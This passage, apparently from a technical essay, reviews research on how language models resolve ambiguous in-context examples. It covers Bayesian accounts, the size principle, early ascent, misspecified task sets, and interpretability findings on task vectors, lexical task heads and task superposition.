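This is only indirect evidence about ambiguous demonstrations. The models had to write down their hypotheses, whereas Deora and colleagues looked at which rule GPT-4 followed when it labelled new inputs. A model might also prefer simple explanations but fail to find them in a complicated world.

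Stated rules can still be informative. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), the rules GPT-4 stated largely agreed with how it classified examples, which suggests that both came from the same internal representation. GPT-4's rules were longer than those of a Bayesian model built to favour short ones, but people may not strongly prefer short rules either, according to the paper.

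### How well the Bayesian account fits

The best quantitative support for this account comes from an experiment that varied the prior and the evidence separately. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a particular type of person, such as a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as that person would.

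They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activity inside the network to make some behaviour more likely. On their account, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence. The log of the posterior odds is then a sum:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds})=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $m$ the strength of the steering and $N$ the number of examples. The numbers $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how strongly the model responds to each.

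This formula predicts that the probability will rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off, and that steering will make the rise happen earlier or later. The model behaved this way, and the formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The pattern was similar when the researchers swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news.

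The exponent $1-\alpha$ departs from the textbook calculation, which counts every example in full. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four separating examples would count as two, so it would take four hikers instead of two to raise the outdoor rule's probability from 10 to 98 percent.

The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the prior from the model's behaviour instead of measuring it independently, and their formula matches averages over many prompts better than it matches individual answers. They compared only two possibilities at a time, and their analysis treated every example as evidence for the new character. They did not test examples like the ducks, which should not change the odds.

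Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) answer no to the question in their title, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In one test, they show a model fifty tosses of a biased coin and record its probability of heads for the next toss. They then have the model generate more tosses, add these to the prompt and record the probability again. For a Bayesian model, the probability should stay the same on average over many repetitions, because the generated tosses contain no new information.

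With 25 invented tosses, most models largely passed, but GPT-4 did not. With 100, the models failed more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In another test, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became more certain as they saw more data, but more slowly than a Bayesian reasoner would.

The tests used artificial data and models that are now old. They also assume that the order of the data does not matter, which is true of coin tosses but not of most text. A model whose prior treats order as informative might therefore fail the tests and still be consistent with that prior. But order can also affect a model's answers when it carries no information, as it did for the conflicting arithmetic examples. In the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40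 percentage points.

Some models may hardly use a prior over tasks. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used a game in which players see one or more numbers and judge which others belong with them. People generalised from a single number, but GPT-o1-mini mostly did not. The paper attributes this to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rule that makes the examples most probable, regardless of how plausible it was beforehand. If the only example is 16, that rule is "16 and nothing else".

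Maximum likelihood cannot decide between the animal rule and the outdoor rule, because both make the labels equally probable. Something else must decide between them, even if it is only a quirk of the network's design. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that every learner has such biases, and cites evidence that networks with different designs generalise differently from the same ambiguous data. The argument that training and design must determine the bear's label therefore doesn't depend on models being Bayesian.

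The claim that the odds stay at 9 to 1 does require it. In a real model, more ducks in canyons may shift the odds even though they contain no evidence about which rule the user meant. The first few examples also make a model's answers worse, an effect known as early ascent.

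## How more examples can make a model surer of the wrong task

Sentences about ducks in canyons can change the odds a model assigns to each rule, even though their labels fit both, because people with different tasks in mind may choose different sentences. If the model misjudges how the user chose the examples, or if none of its candidate tasks is the right one, more examples can make it more certain of a task the user did not intend.

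### Evidence from the choice of inputs

For each demonstration, the likelihood ratio between the animal rule $A$ and the outdoor rule $O$ has two factors. The first compares how typical the input is of people who have each rule in mind, and the second compares how well each rule predicts the label:

$$\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid O)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid A)}{P(x_i\mid O)}\times\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,O)}.$$

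For sentences about ducks in canyons, the last factor is always 1. But suppose people who mean animals write such sentences twice as often as people who mean the outdoors. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the animal rule, and ten multiply them by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A model that initially gave the outdoor rule a probability of 99 percent would end up giving the animal rule 91 percent, even though no label was evidence against the outdoor rule.

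This inference is sound if the user picked each sentence separately, as other users do. It goes wrong if the user means the outdoor rule and copied all ten sentences from a picture book about ducks. The user then made only one choice, which book to copy from, so the evidence should change the odds by a factor of about 2 instead of 1,024.

Psychologists have studied one assumption about the choice of examples in detail. Under "strong sampling", each example is a random draw from the cases that the rule covers. If a rule $h$ covers $|h|$ cases, each has probability $1/|h|$, so $n$ examples have probability

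$$\frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

if they all fit the rule, and zero otherwise. A narrow rule that fits therefore gains on a broad one with every example. This is the size principle, and Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, credit the approach to Tenenbaum and Griffiths. Under "weak sampling", the choice of examples has nothing to do with the rule, and two rules that both fit keep their original odds.

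The standard illustration is the number game, the guessing game in which GPT-o1-mini mostly failed to generalise. It uses the numbers from 1 to 100. The examples 16, 4 and 2 are all even, but they are also all powers of two. The range contains fifty even numbers and only six powers of two, excluding 1. Strong sampling therefore favours the powers of two by $(50/6)^3$, or about 579 to 1. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be quite a coincidence that all three examples were powers of two.

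The size principle is most useful when a prompt contains only positive examples, which cannot rule out a broader rule. If the four types of sentence are equally common, the animal rule labels half of all sentences X, and the "either" rule labels three quarters X. If ten sentences drawn at random from those labelled X all mention animals, they favour the animal rule by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The same reasoning applies to the thousand approved refunds without a gift card. If one refund request in a hundred involves a gift card, and the company's staff would have approved those too, a thousand random approvals would almost certainly include some. Their absence favours the rule against gift cards by $(1/0.99)^{1000}$, or about 23,000 to 1. But if another department handles all gift cards, the same thousand refunds are no evidence of a rule against them.

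Navarro and colleagues give a homelier case of the same mistake. Someone in Australia tries four beers, two of them the same brand, and all have an alcohol content of 4.5 or 4.6 percent. Strong sampling would make it very likely that all beers lie between 4 and 5 percent. But the four came from similar bars in one country, and a Belgian beer can have 8.5 percent. A cautious learner might assume that only a share $\theta$ of the examples are truly random draws from the rule, which gives each fitting example the probability

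$$(1-\theta)\frac{1}{|X|}+\theta\frac{1}{|h|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of all possible cases. For the powers of two and the even numbers, the caution has this effect:

| Share of random draws, $\theta$ | Factor per example | Odds for powers of two after three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 579 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 204 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 13 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Even |

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the odds still grow exponentially with the number of examples, so this kind of caution only delays mistaken certainty.

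In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most participants generalised as if they believed in some mixture of strong and weak sampling, with large differences between individuals. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the experimenter made strong sampling explicit, but still not consistently. However, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle more directly than earlier work had and found support for it across a varied collection of datasets.

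The evidence that language models follow it is weaker. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tested models on the number game and on lists of prominent cities, and one of its comparisons found no sign of the effect in either. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares people and models on psychological experiments, includes a case with the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only two of eleven participants thought that 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, citing the fact that all the numbers were odd.

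By the size principle, the examples favour "numbers from 15 to 39" over "odd numbers" by $2^3$, or 8 to 1, because the first rule has 25 members and the second has 50. A strong prior for odd numbers could outweigh that, but hardly by enough to justify unanimity. *CogGym* selected this trial because people and models disagreed on it, so the trial does not show how often they disagree. If models often neglect the size principle, they miss some useful evidence about narrow rules, but they also avoid some of the errors the principle causes.

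### Early ascent

Inputs can mislead a model even when the labels distinguish the tasks. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" followed by its Korean translation, then asked "What is the color of banana?" The label showed that the task was translation, but the inputs looked like quiz questions, and GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the second question.

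Lin and Lee use such cases to explain early ascent, in which a model's error rises with the first few examples and then falls with more. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent with no examples, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with several.

Lin and Lee's theory concerns simple tasks. In one dimension, a task has a slope $w$ and inputs scattered around a typical value $\mu$, and the label of an input $x$ is $wx$ plus noise. The training data contain several groups of similar tasks. Group $m$ makes up a share $\pi_m$ of the data, and its tasks cluster around a centre $(\mu_m, w_m)$. Lin and Lee work out what an ideal predictor trained on such data would do with a prompt whose examples have typical input $\mu^*$ and slope $w^*$.

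The examples affect the prediction in two ways. Re-weighting changes the probability of each group, as in an ordinary choice between tasks. Shifting moves each group's centre towards the slope that the examples follow:

$$\tilde{w}_m=w^*+\frac{w_m-w^*}{1+\delta_w\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Here $\delta_w$ is the variance of the slopes within a group divided by the variance of the label noise. If the slopes within each group vary little, $\delta_w$ is small and the centres hardly move at first. The model therefore selects a familiar task when it has a few examples and learns a new one when it has many. Lin and Lee call these task retrieval and task learning.

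Their worked case has two equally common groups. One has inputs around +1 and a slope of −1, and the other has inputs around −1 and a slope of +1. The prompt combines inputs around +1 with a slope of +1, so its inputs resemble the first group and its labels follow the second. For small numbers of examples, each input adds 2 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first group, on average, and each label subtracts only 1. With $k$ examples and one query, which has an input but no label, the typical odds of the wrong group are

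$$e^{2(k+1)-k}=e^{k+2}.$$

The predictor's odds in favor of the wrong slope rise from 7 to 1 with no examples to 20 to 1 with one and about 1,100 to 1 with five, even though every label is evidence for the right slope.

Growing certainty raises the error only if the group that wins is worse than the mixture the model started with. Lin and Lee's theorem makes this precise. The group that wins, $\alpha$, is the one with the smallest total mismatch to the examples in inputs and labels. In one dimension, the mismatch is

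$$\frac{(\mu_m-\mu^*)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(w_m x-w^*x)^2\big]}{2\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ measure the scatter of inputs and labels in training. Let $F(x)$ be the model's prediction with no examples. If

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F(x)-w^*x)^2\big]<\mathbb{E}\big[(w_\alpha x-w^*x)^2\big],$$

and the groups are tight enough, then some number of examples gives a higher error than none. In the worked case, the mismatch is 1 for the misleading group and 2 for the other. The expected squared error is about 7.2 with no examples and 8 for a model that relies entirely on the misleading group, so the condition holds. The model does slightly better while it still gives some weight to both groups.

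In Lin and Lee's simulations with these groups, wrong retrieval dominated up to 32 examples before the error began to fall. Lin and Lee also trained ten-layer transformers on 30,000 batches of 256 sequences from similar mixtures. The networks' predictions came close to the ideal ones, but less so as the number of groups or dimensions grew. Early ascent also appeared in transformers in two settings beyond straight lines, one with curved functions and one with six discrete symbols. The group whose inputs resembled the prompt's made up only 10 percent of the training data in the first setting and 4 percent in the second, so a misleading task does not have to be common.

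In a test closer to ordinary use, Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 pairs of two-digit numbers joined by a question mark, with answers one higher than the sum, such as 154 for 73 ? 80. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum and how often the intended answer.

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
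| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

Every example contradicted ordinary addition, yet the first two made GPT-4 more than twice as likely to use it. This is not strictly early ascent, because accuracy on the intended task started at zero and could not fall. But the change may be worse for a user than a small loss of accuracy. In three of the four sample replies that Lin and Lee print for prompts without examples, GPT-4 said it could not tell what the operation was. With two examples, all four sample replies gave only a number, with no sign of doubt. Three gave the ordinary sum, and the fourth was wrong under either rule.

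### Competing algorithms

Lin and Lee treat the model as one ideal reasoner with a prior over groups of tasks. A rival account is that a network contains several algorithms, and the length of the prompt helps determine which one prevails. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one, and the training data used between 4 and 2,048 chains.

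A weighted blend of four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Two of them compare the sequence with the chains from training and predict from those that fit best. The other two predict only from counts in the sequence itself. Each approach has one version that uses the frequencies of single symbols and another that uses the frequencies of adjacent pairs.

Early ascent appeared in networks trained for long enough on 32 chains. These networks predicted mainly by retrieval from pairs of symbols when the sequence was short, and relied more on a counting algorithm when it was longer.

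When a sequence comes from a new chain, retrieval can get worse as the sequence grows. Retrieval averages over many stored chains when the sequence is short and settles on the nearest one as it gets longer. Park and colleagues show that the nearest stored chain is often a worse guide than the average of all of them. If tasks are long lists of independent random numbers, a new task typically lies at a squared distance of 1 from the average, in suitable units, but at 2 from any other task, because the two tasks deviate from the average independently. Some stored task will probably be close by chance if the space has few dimensions, but even the nearest is usually far away if it has many.

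In both accounts, the model first retrieves a familiar task and later learns from the prompt, and Park and colleagues note that retrieval and counting are both Bayesian inference with different priors. But Lin and Lee assume a perfectly trained predictor, so in their account the training data alone determine how the model responds to a given prompt. Park and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data switched algorithms as training went on, and that wider networks relied more on retrieval. If that also holds for large models, the training data alone would not be enough to predict early ascent.

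GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA does not show which of them is right. It also fits Xie and colleagues' explanation for early ascent in their artificial data, that the unusual format of a prompt with examples distracts the model at first. Lin and Lee's translation prompt is better evidence that inputs can trigger the wrong task, but it is a single prompt.

### When the intended task is not among the candidates

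A sequence from a chain that a network has never seen is an example of a more general problem. If the intended task is missing from the candidate class, a Bayesian reasoner cannot move towards it. The statistician Robert Berk analysed this situation in 1966. As examples accumulate, belief gathers on the candidate $f$ with the highest average log-likelihood,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x,f)\big],$$

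however poor that candidate is.

Suppose a user wants an X for birds, but the model considers only the animal rule and the outdoor rule. In the user's sentences, 10 percent describe animals other than birds, so the animal rule is wrong about 10 percent of them. Suppose the outdoor rule is wrong about 20 percent. The model assumes that users mislabel 15 percent of sentences at random, so it gives each label a probability of 0.85 under a rule that predicts it and 0.15 under a rule that does not. Each additional mismatch therefore divides a rule's odds by $0.85/0.15\approx 5.7$. In forty sentences, the animal rule will typically have four mismatches and the outdoor rule eight, so the odds are

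$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{8-4}\approx 1{,}031\text{ to }1$$

in favour of the animal rule. After a hundred sentences they are about 34 million to 1. The rule is still wrong one time in ten.

These odds are typical, but individual prompts vary widely. If the two rules' errors are independent, the outdoor rule will have fewer mismatches in about 8 percent of forty-sentence prompts, and the model will then favour the worse rule.

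The assumption about noise also hides the problem. If the model assumed that every label was correct, a single bear labelled Y would contradict the animal rule, and if some other label had already excluded the outdoor rule, the identified set would be empty. But because the model expects six mismatches in forty examples, it treats four as the work of an unusually careful user. It then gets every sentence about a bear wrong, and a check of its average confidence would not reveal this, because it gives its answers a probability of about 85 percent and 90 percent of them are right.

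The pattern of the errors would reveal the problem. If labels were wrong at random 15 percent of the time, the chance that all four sentences about bears and other non-birds had wrong labels would be $0.15^4$, or about 1 in 2,000. A model might detect from this that its list of rules is too short, but only if it checks which sentences cause the mismatches instead of just counting them.

### Which of these errors more examples repair

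More examples of the same kind make the error about ducks worse. Separating examples can correct it, but there must be enough of them. With 5 percent label noise, a hiker in a meadow labelled X multiplies the odds of the outdoor rule by 19, while each duck divides them by 2. (This assumes that both groups of users write about hikers equally often.) The outdoor rule gains in the long run only if

$$s\log 19>(1-s)\log 2,$$

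where $s$ is the share of hikers among the examples. That requires a share above 19 percent. If one example in ten is a hiker, a longer prompt will still make the model surer of animals. The theorem of Tong and colleagues, in which examples eventually reveal the intended task, does not cover this case because it assumes that the inputs, too, are random draws from that task.

In early ascent, the error eventually falls as long as the labels keep adding information. GPT-4 needed about eight examples to learn to add one to a sum. Shifting is much slower in Lin and Lee's two-group case. With $\delta_w$ at 0.000625 and an average $x^2$ of 2, the misleading group's centre takes about 800 examples to move halfway to the right slope. If the inputs have several dimensions, the examples must also vary in all of them, because shifting corrects a group's centre only in the directions that the inputs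 cover, however long the prompt is.

More examples never correct the error if the model gives the intended task a prior probability of zero, but they can if the prior is only very small. Suppose the model initially treats the bird rule as a million times less likely than the animal rule. The bird rule fits all the labels, so every 40 sentences multiply its odds against the animal rule by about 1,000. The two rules are about equally likely after 80 sentences, and the bird rule is about 1,000 times more likely after 120.

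Training gives an unfamiliar task some probability in the first place. The networks that Park and colleagues trained on only a few chains predicted new chains badly. Early in training, networks trained on more than about 64 chains predicted new chains almost as well as familiar ones, because they had begun to count transitions in the sequence instead of retrieving a stored chain. But with 128 chains, further training slightly improved predictions for familiar chains and made those for new chains worse again, as the networks slowly returned to retrieval.

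## Competing task representations inside the network

So far, the odds a model gives each task have come from theory or from the model's answers. Researchers can also look inside the network for a task representation, the activity that encodes which task the model is doing, and see how it changes when a prompt fits more than one task.

Most of this work concerns attention heads. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token to another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 of them.

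Activation patching tests what a part of the network does. Researchers record that part's activity while the model processes one prompt, then insert it while the model processes another. If the output changes to match the first prompt, the activity helps cause the output.

### Extracting a task from a prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with "Plum" so that the activity they recorded could not already contain the answer. They then recorded the activity at the last arrow in a middle layer and patched it into a run on "Corn →" with no examples. Across 18 simple tasks, the patched models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor the patch, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent.

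The patch could even override examples in the prompt. When the examples demonstrated giving the last item of a list but the patch came from the task of giving the first item, the model gave the first item 78 percent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to a few attention heads. They shuffled the labels in a prompt so that it no longer conveyed a task, then patched in each head's average activity from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they selected the ten most influential heads $\mathcal{A}$ and added up their average outputs $\bar{a}^t$ for a task $t$:

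$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar{a}^{\,t}.$$

The result is a function vector. Adding it to the network's activity on an input without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and a similar vector raised Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only inputs that the models answered correctly with ten examples. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word, but it did so 68 percent of the time when the vector was added.

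*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* explains how several examples produce one vector. The function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of the vectors $v_i$ that the individual examples produce:

$$v\approx\sum_i w_i v_i.$$

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had already conjectured something similar. The weights matter when some examples are ambiguous, and they depend partly on how much the heads attend to each example. In one test, three of ten verbs showed that the task was to give the past tense, and the other seven were ambiguous, like "cut". When the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information, the three clear verbs got 32 percent of the attention on the examples, close to an even split. In the intact model, they got 61 percent.

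The network can therefore favour examples that separate the tasks without being instructed to, at least in toy tasks like this one. But a prompt containing only ducks in canyons has no such example for attention to shift to.

### When the task becomes usable

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested where in a prompt the task representation appears. The prompts were questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", and the main models were from Google's Gemma 3 series.

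Once the prompt had shown a complete example, a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the activity at any of these repeated markers. Patching in activity from the colon just before an answer made the model perform the task on a new input, but patching in activity from the other markers mostly had no effect. Information about the task is therefore present through most of the prompt, but usually in a form that does not by itself make the model perform the task. Even if a classifier detected the outdoor rule in the middle of the sorting prompt, the model might still use the animal rule on the bear.

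The representation at the colon became more effective with more examples in 12 of 14 simple tasks. The other two tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list. The models learned to do this from examples, but a patch recovered less than half of the accuracy even with 32 examples, so one vector at one token does not capture everything a model uses to perform a task.

When an answer had several parts that each required a different task, patching the colon helped with only the first part. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before those parts. A model can therefore put off part of the choice between tasks until it has written some of its answer.

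### Heads that name the task

A prompt can also give the same task as an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions and compared the 20 most influential heads for instructions with the 20 most influential for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 models.

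Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone, which supports the usual advice to give a model both instructions and examples. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger signal rather than extra information. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method could have missed a representation that both kinds of prompt share.

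Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a possible task representation. They used the logit lens, a technique that translates activity inside a network into the words it most strongly promotes. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads "The capital city of Japan is", the top words for one of its attention heads include "cities" and "towns". When the prompt asks who makes the Mini E, an electric car, the top words for the same head include "companies" and "firms". These words describe the task rather than the answer, so the researchers call such heads lexical task heads.

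A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of words that describe the task. It counts for a style of prompt (instructions or examples) if this happens in at least 10 percent of the prompts in that style. Both thresholds are low. The results could also depend on which words are on the list, but lists written by three other language models yielded comparable heads.

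Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73 percent of the lexical task heads were common to instructions and examples. This does not contradict Davidson and colleagues' findings, because lexical task heads and function-vector heads are largely different. The 73 percent figure is based only on prompts that the model answered correctly.

Patching is better evidence that these heads matter. Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average activity on prompts that asked for capitals, then patched it, at various strengths, into the bare prompt "Japan:". Depending on the task, this recovered 10 to 90 percent of the model's performance, whether the activity came from prompts with instructions or prompts with examples. Activity from the same heads on a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. For tasks near the lower end of that range, the model's performance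 must depend mostly on other parts of the network.

A separate group from the lexical task heads, the retrieval heads, supplies the answer, which is among their top words, such as "Tokyo" for Japan. When the researchers amplified the lexical task heads on prompts that the model had got wrong, more retrieval heads favoured the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. The model then answered some of these prompts correctly.

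The effect extends to longer outputs. On a set of programming problems whose prompts called for JavaScript, amplifying the heads for "Python" made the model switch to Python in 90 percent of its attempts. Amplifying them too much made it write the word "Python" over and over.

More examples also tended to activate more lexical task heads or activate them more strongly, and accuracy rose with this activity in 14 of the 17 tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that these heads may be one place where the network accumulates the evidence that Bigelow and colleagues described as posterior odds.

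A task does not necessarily correspond to one set of heads. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, looking at the circuit (the set of connected parts) that explained a model's behaviour on each variant. In fewer than half of the pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other.

### North Korea and the Bluesmobile

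Yang and colleagues noticed that the model answered "America" to the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name the producer of each product. The Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, and the Bluesmobile is the Dodge car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, so the correct answer was "Dodge".

| Input | Name the producer | Name the country |
|---|---|---|
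| Siri (given answer: Apple) | Apple | America |
| Hwasong-6 (given answer: North Korea) | North Korea | North Korea |
| Bluesmobile | Dodge | America |

To find out what had happened, they compared prompts that contained the missile with prompts that had the same number of examples, all of them clear (such as "Gmail: Google"), and the same products in the final question. With the missile in the prompt, fewer lexical task heads for "producer" were active and their output was weaker, while the heads for "country" were more active. In the paper's words, the ambiguity "dilutes the signal for the intended task".

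If these two tasks are the only candidates, the prompt about Siri is strictly unambiguous. Apple is not a country, so the first example rules out "name the country", and the model had enough evidence to answer "Dodge". The missile example may have led the model to the wrong answer, since someone who wanted companies would seldom pick a product made by a state. Its position may also have contributed, because it comes last and, according to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, function-vector heads normally attend more to later examples.

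A simpler explanation for the extra activity in the "country" heads is that they may partly be responding to the words "North Korea", since the prompts with the missile contain a country's name and the clear example does not. The comparison only recorded the heads' activity, so suppressing the "country" heads and checking whether "Dodge" returned would be a stronger test of whether they caused the error.

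A second experiment used lists of numbers. In the clear prompts, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, which fit "choose the even number" but not "choose the first number". The model chose the even number from new lists 94 percent of the time. In the ambiguous prompts, the second example was [4, 3] → 4, so both rules fit, and the model never chose the even number. The heads for "even" were again less active, and those for "first" were more active.

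Country names cannot explain this result. But it is unclear what the heads for "even" encode, because the words that identified them were "pair", "two" and "duo", which could just as well describe lists of two numbers. Both kinds of prompt use such lists, so list length would not explain the difference in activity.

The score fell from 94 to 0 percent because the model followed a different rule from the one the researchers had in mind, not because it became less able. Both rules fit the ambiguous examples, and a user who wanted the first number would probably have been satisfied with the same answers.

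Yang and colleagues call their analyses of ambiguity exploratory and their evidence initial. Their tasks have simple names such as "capital" and "antonym", and the method might miss a task that no single word describes, such as the rule of marking a sentence X only if it has both an animal and an outdoor scene.

### Several tasks at once

A weaker signal for one task alongside a stronger one for another suggests that the network can represent both at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and called it task superposition. They put 20 examples of each of several tasks in one prompt, in random order. One prompt contained sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish. When asked for 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52, 22, 13 and 11 percent.

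The examples in such a prompt conflict with each other, unlike the sentences about ducks in canyons. Superposition is therefore evidence that a model can represent several tasks at once, but not that it always does so when examples are ambiguous.

Models do not need training on mixed prompts to behave this way. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network to copy one character from a string of eight, and each training prompt used only one position. They then gave it a prompt in which half the examples copied the second character and half copied the sixth. The network gave each of the two answers a probability of about 50 percent.

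Inside Llama-3 8B, the task vectors for mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. With two tasks, they fell roughly on the line connecting the two vectors, at a point that depended on the share of examples from each. To test whether this position mattered, the researchers patched in a mixture of the vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$:

$$\lambda V_1+(1-\lambda)V_2.$$

Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 shifted the model's probability from one task's answer to the other's. But the patched model gave more probability to irrelevant answers, and shifted less evenly, than a model that read mixed examples. Mixing vectors therefore explains only part of superposition.

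The mixture can also differ from the proportions of examples in the prompt. When the prompt had equal numbers of examples for each task, GPT-3.5 was much more likely to name a country's capital than to name its continent or write its name in capital letters. Larger Qwen-1.5 models generally came closer to the prompt's proportions.

### How a mixture becomes one answer

A reader doesn't see these probabilities. As with the bear, a system that always outputs the most probable token would give the same answer every time. A system that samples would sometimes answer 91 + 83 in another form, but any single answer would still look as if the model had represented only one task.

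Longer answers hide the mixture further. Xiong and colleagues describe a "generation collapse", in which the model tends to settle on one task after its first token. Bayes' rule shows why this should happen:

$$P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt, first token})\propto P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{first token}\mid\text{task, prompt}).$$

Suppose addition in English has a probability of 13 percent, and the model happens to begin its answer with "one". None of the other three tasks would produce an answer that starts with that word, so the probability of addition in English rises to nearly 100 percent, and "hundred" is almost certain to follow. The model's first word has the same effect as a separating example, although it contains no new information about what the user wants.

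Averaging token probabilities can make a whole answer look confident even when one token had a low probability. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.13 and the other four have 0.99 each, the average is 0.82. Someone checking for doubt would have to look at the token where the tasks diverge.

The format of the prompt can also leave the model no room to express doubt. Each example about a product is followed by a single name, so a model that copies the format will also give a single name. This may also be why GPT-4, after two examples, stopped expressing doubt about the question mark between numbers.

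The claim that competing heads lead to confident errors still rests partly on inference. Yang and colleagues measure a head's strength by the size of its output, which is not a probability. A strong signal may also mean different things in different models. Li and colleagues found that adding examples tended to shrink task vectors in the Gemma models but enlarge them in some Qwen3 models, although it generally improved the representations in both.

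In the two main experiments, Yang and colleagues compared heads and final answers on ambiguous prompts, while Xiong and colleagues measured probabilities on prompts with conflicting examples. Neither experiment shows how sure the model was of "America".

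## Controlled tests of task ambiguity

A tester can call an answer such as "America" a mistake only if they know which tasks fit the prompt and which one the user intended. Some researchers build their prompts so that they know both.

Such tests can measure whether a model finds the intended task, meaning that it labels new inputs correctly, whether it can state the rule, and whether it notices when the prompt leaves the answer open. A model may have some of these abilities without the others. In the sorting example, a model that has seen the hiker labelled X could correctly label the bear Y and still say, when asked, that X stands for animals. If the prompt left out the hiker, the model could label the bear without indicating that the other label was equally possible.

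### Finding the intended task

AmbiBench, the source of the duck and researcher sentences, mainly measures the first ability. Its six features form three pairs, and each sentence contains one pair. The label for "He is in the museum with the rabbi" could depend on the pronoun or the religious leader. The label for "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio" could depend on the proper noun or the negation.

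In one test, the prompt has two sentences whose labels could be based on either of two features, followed by a sentence whose label depends on which feature is used. An informative instruction names the feature that determines the label, and an uninformative one replaces its name with "category withheld". Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.

When the category is withheld, no learner can average more than 50 percent, for the same reason that no learner can satisfy two users who send the same prompt but mean different things. This version therefore mostly tests whether a model answers in the right format. Several models failed to do so, writing letters such as Z.

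People labelled every sentence correctly when the intended feature was negation, even though nothing in the prompt pointed to it. With 51 participants split across six features, this result comes from only eight or nine people, but the chance of eight correct guesses in a row is just 1 in 256. People seem to find the word "not" especially noticeable, which would mislead them when the intended feature was a proper noun in the same sentence.

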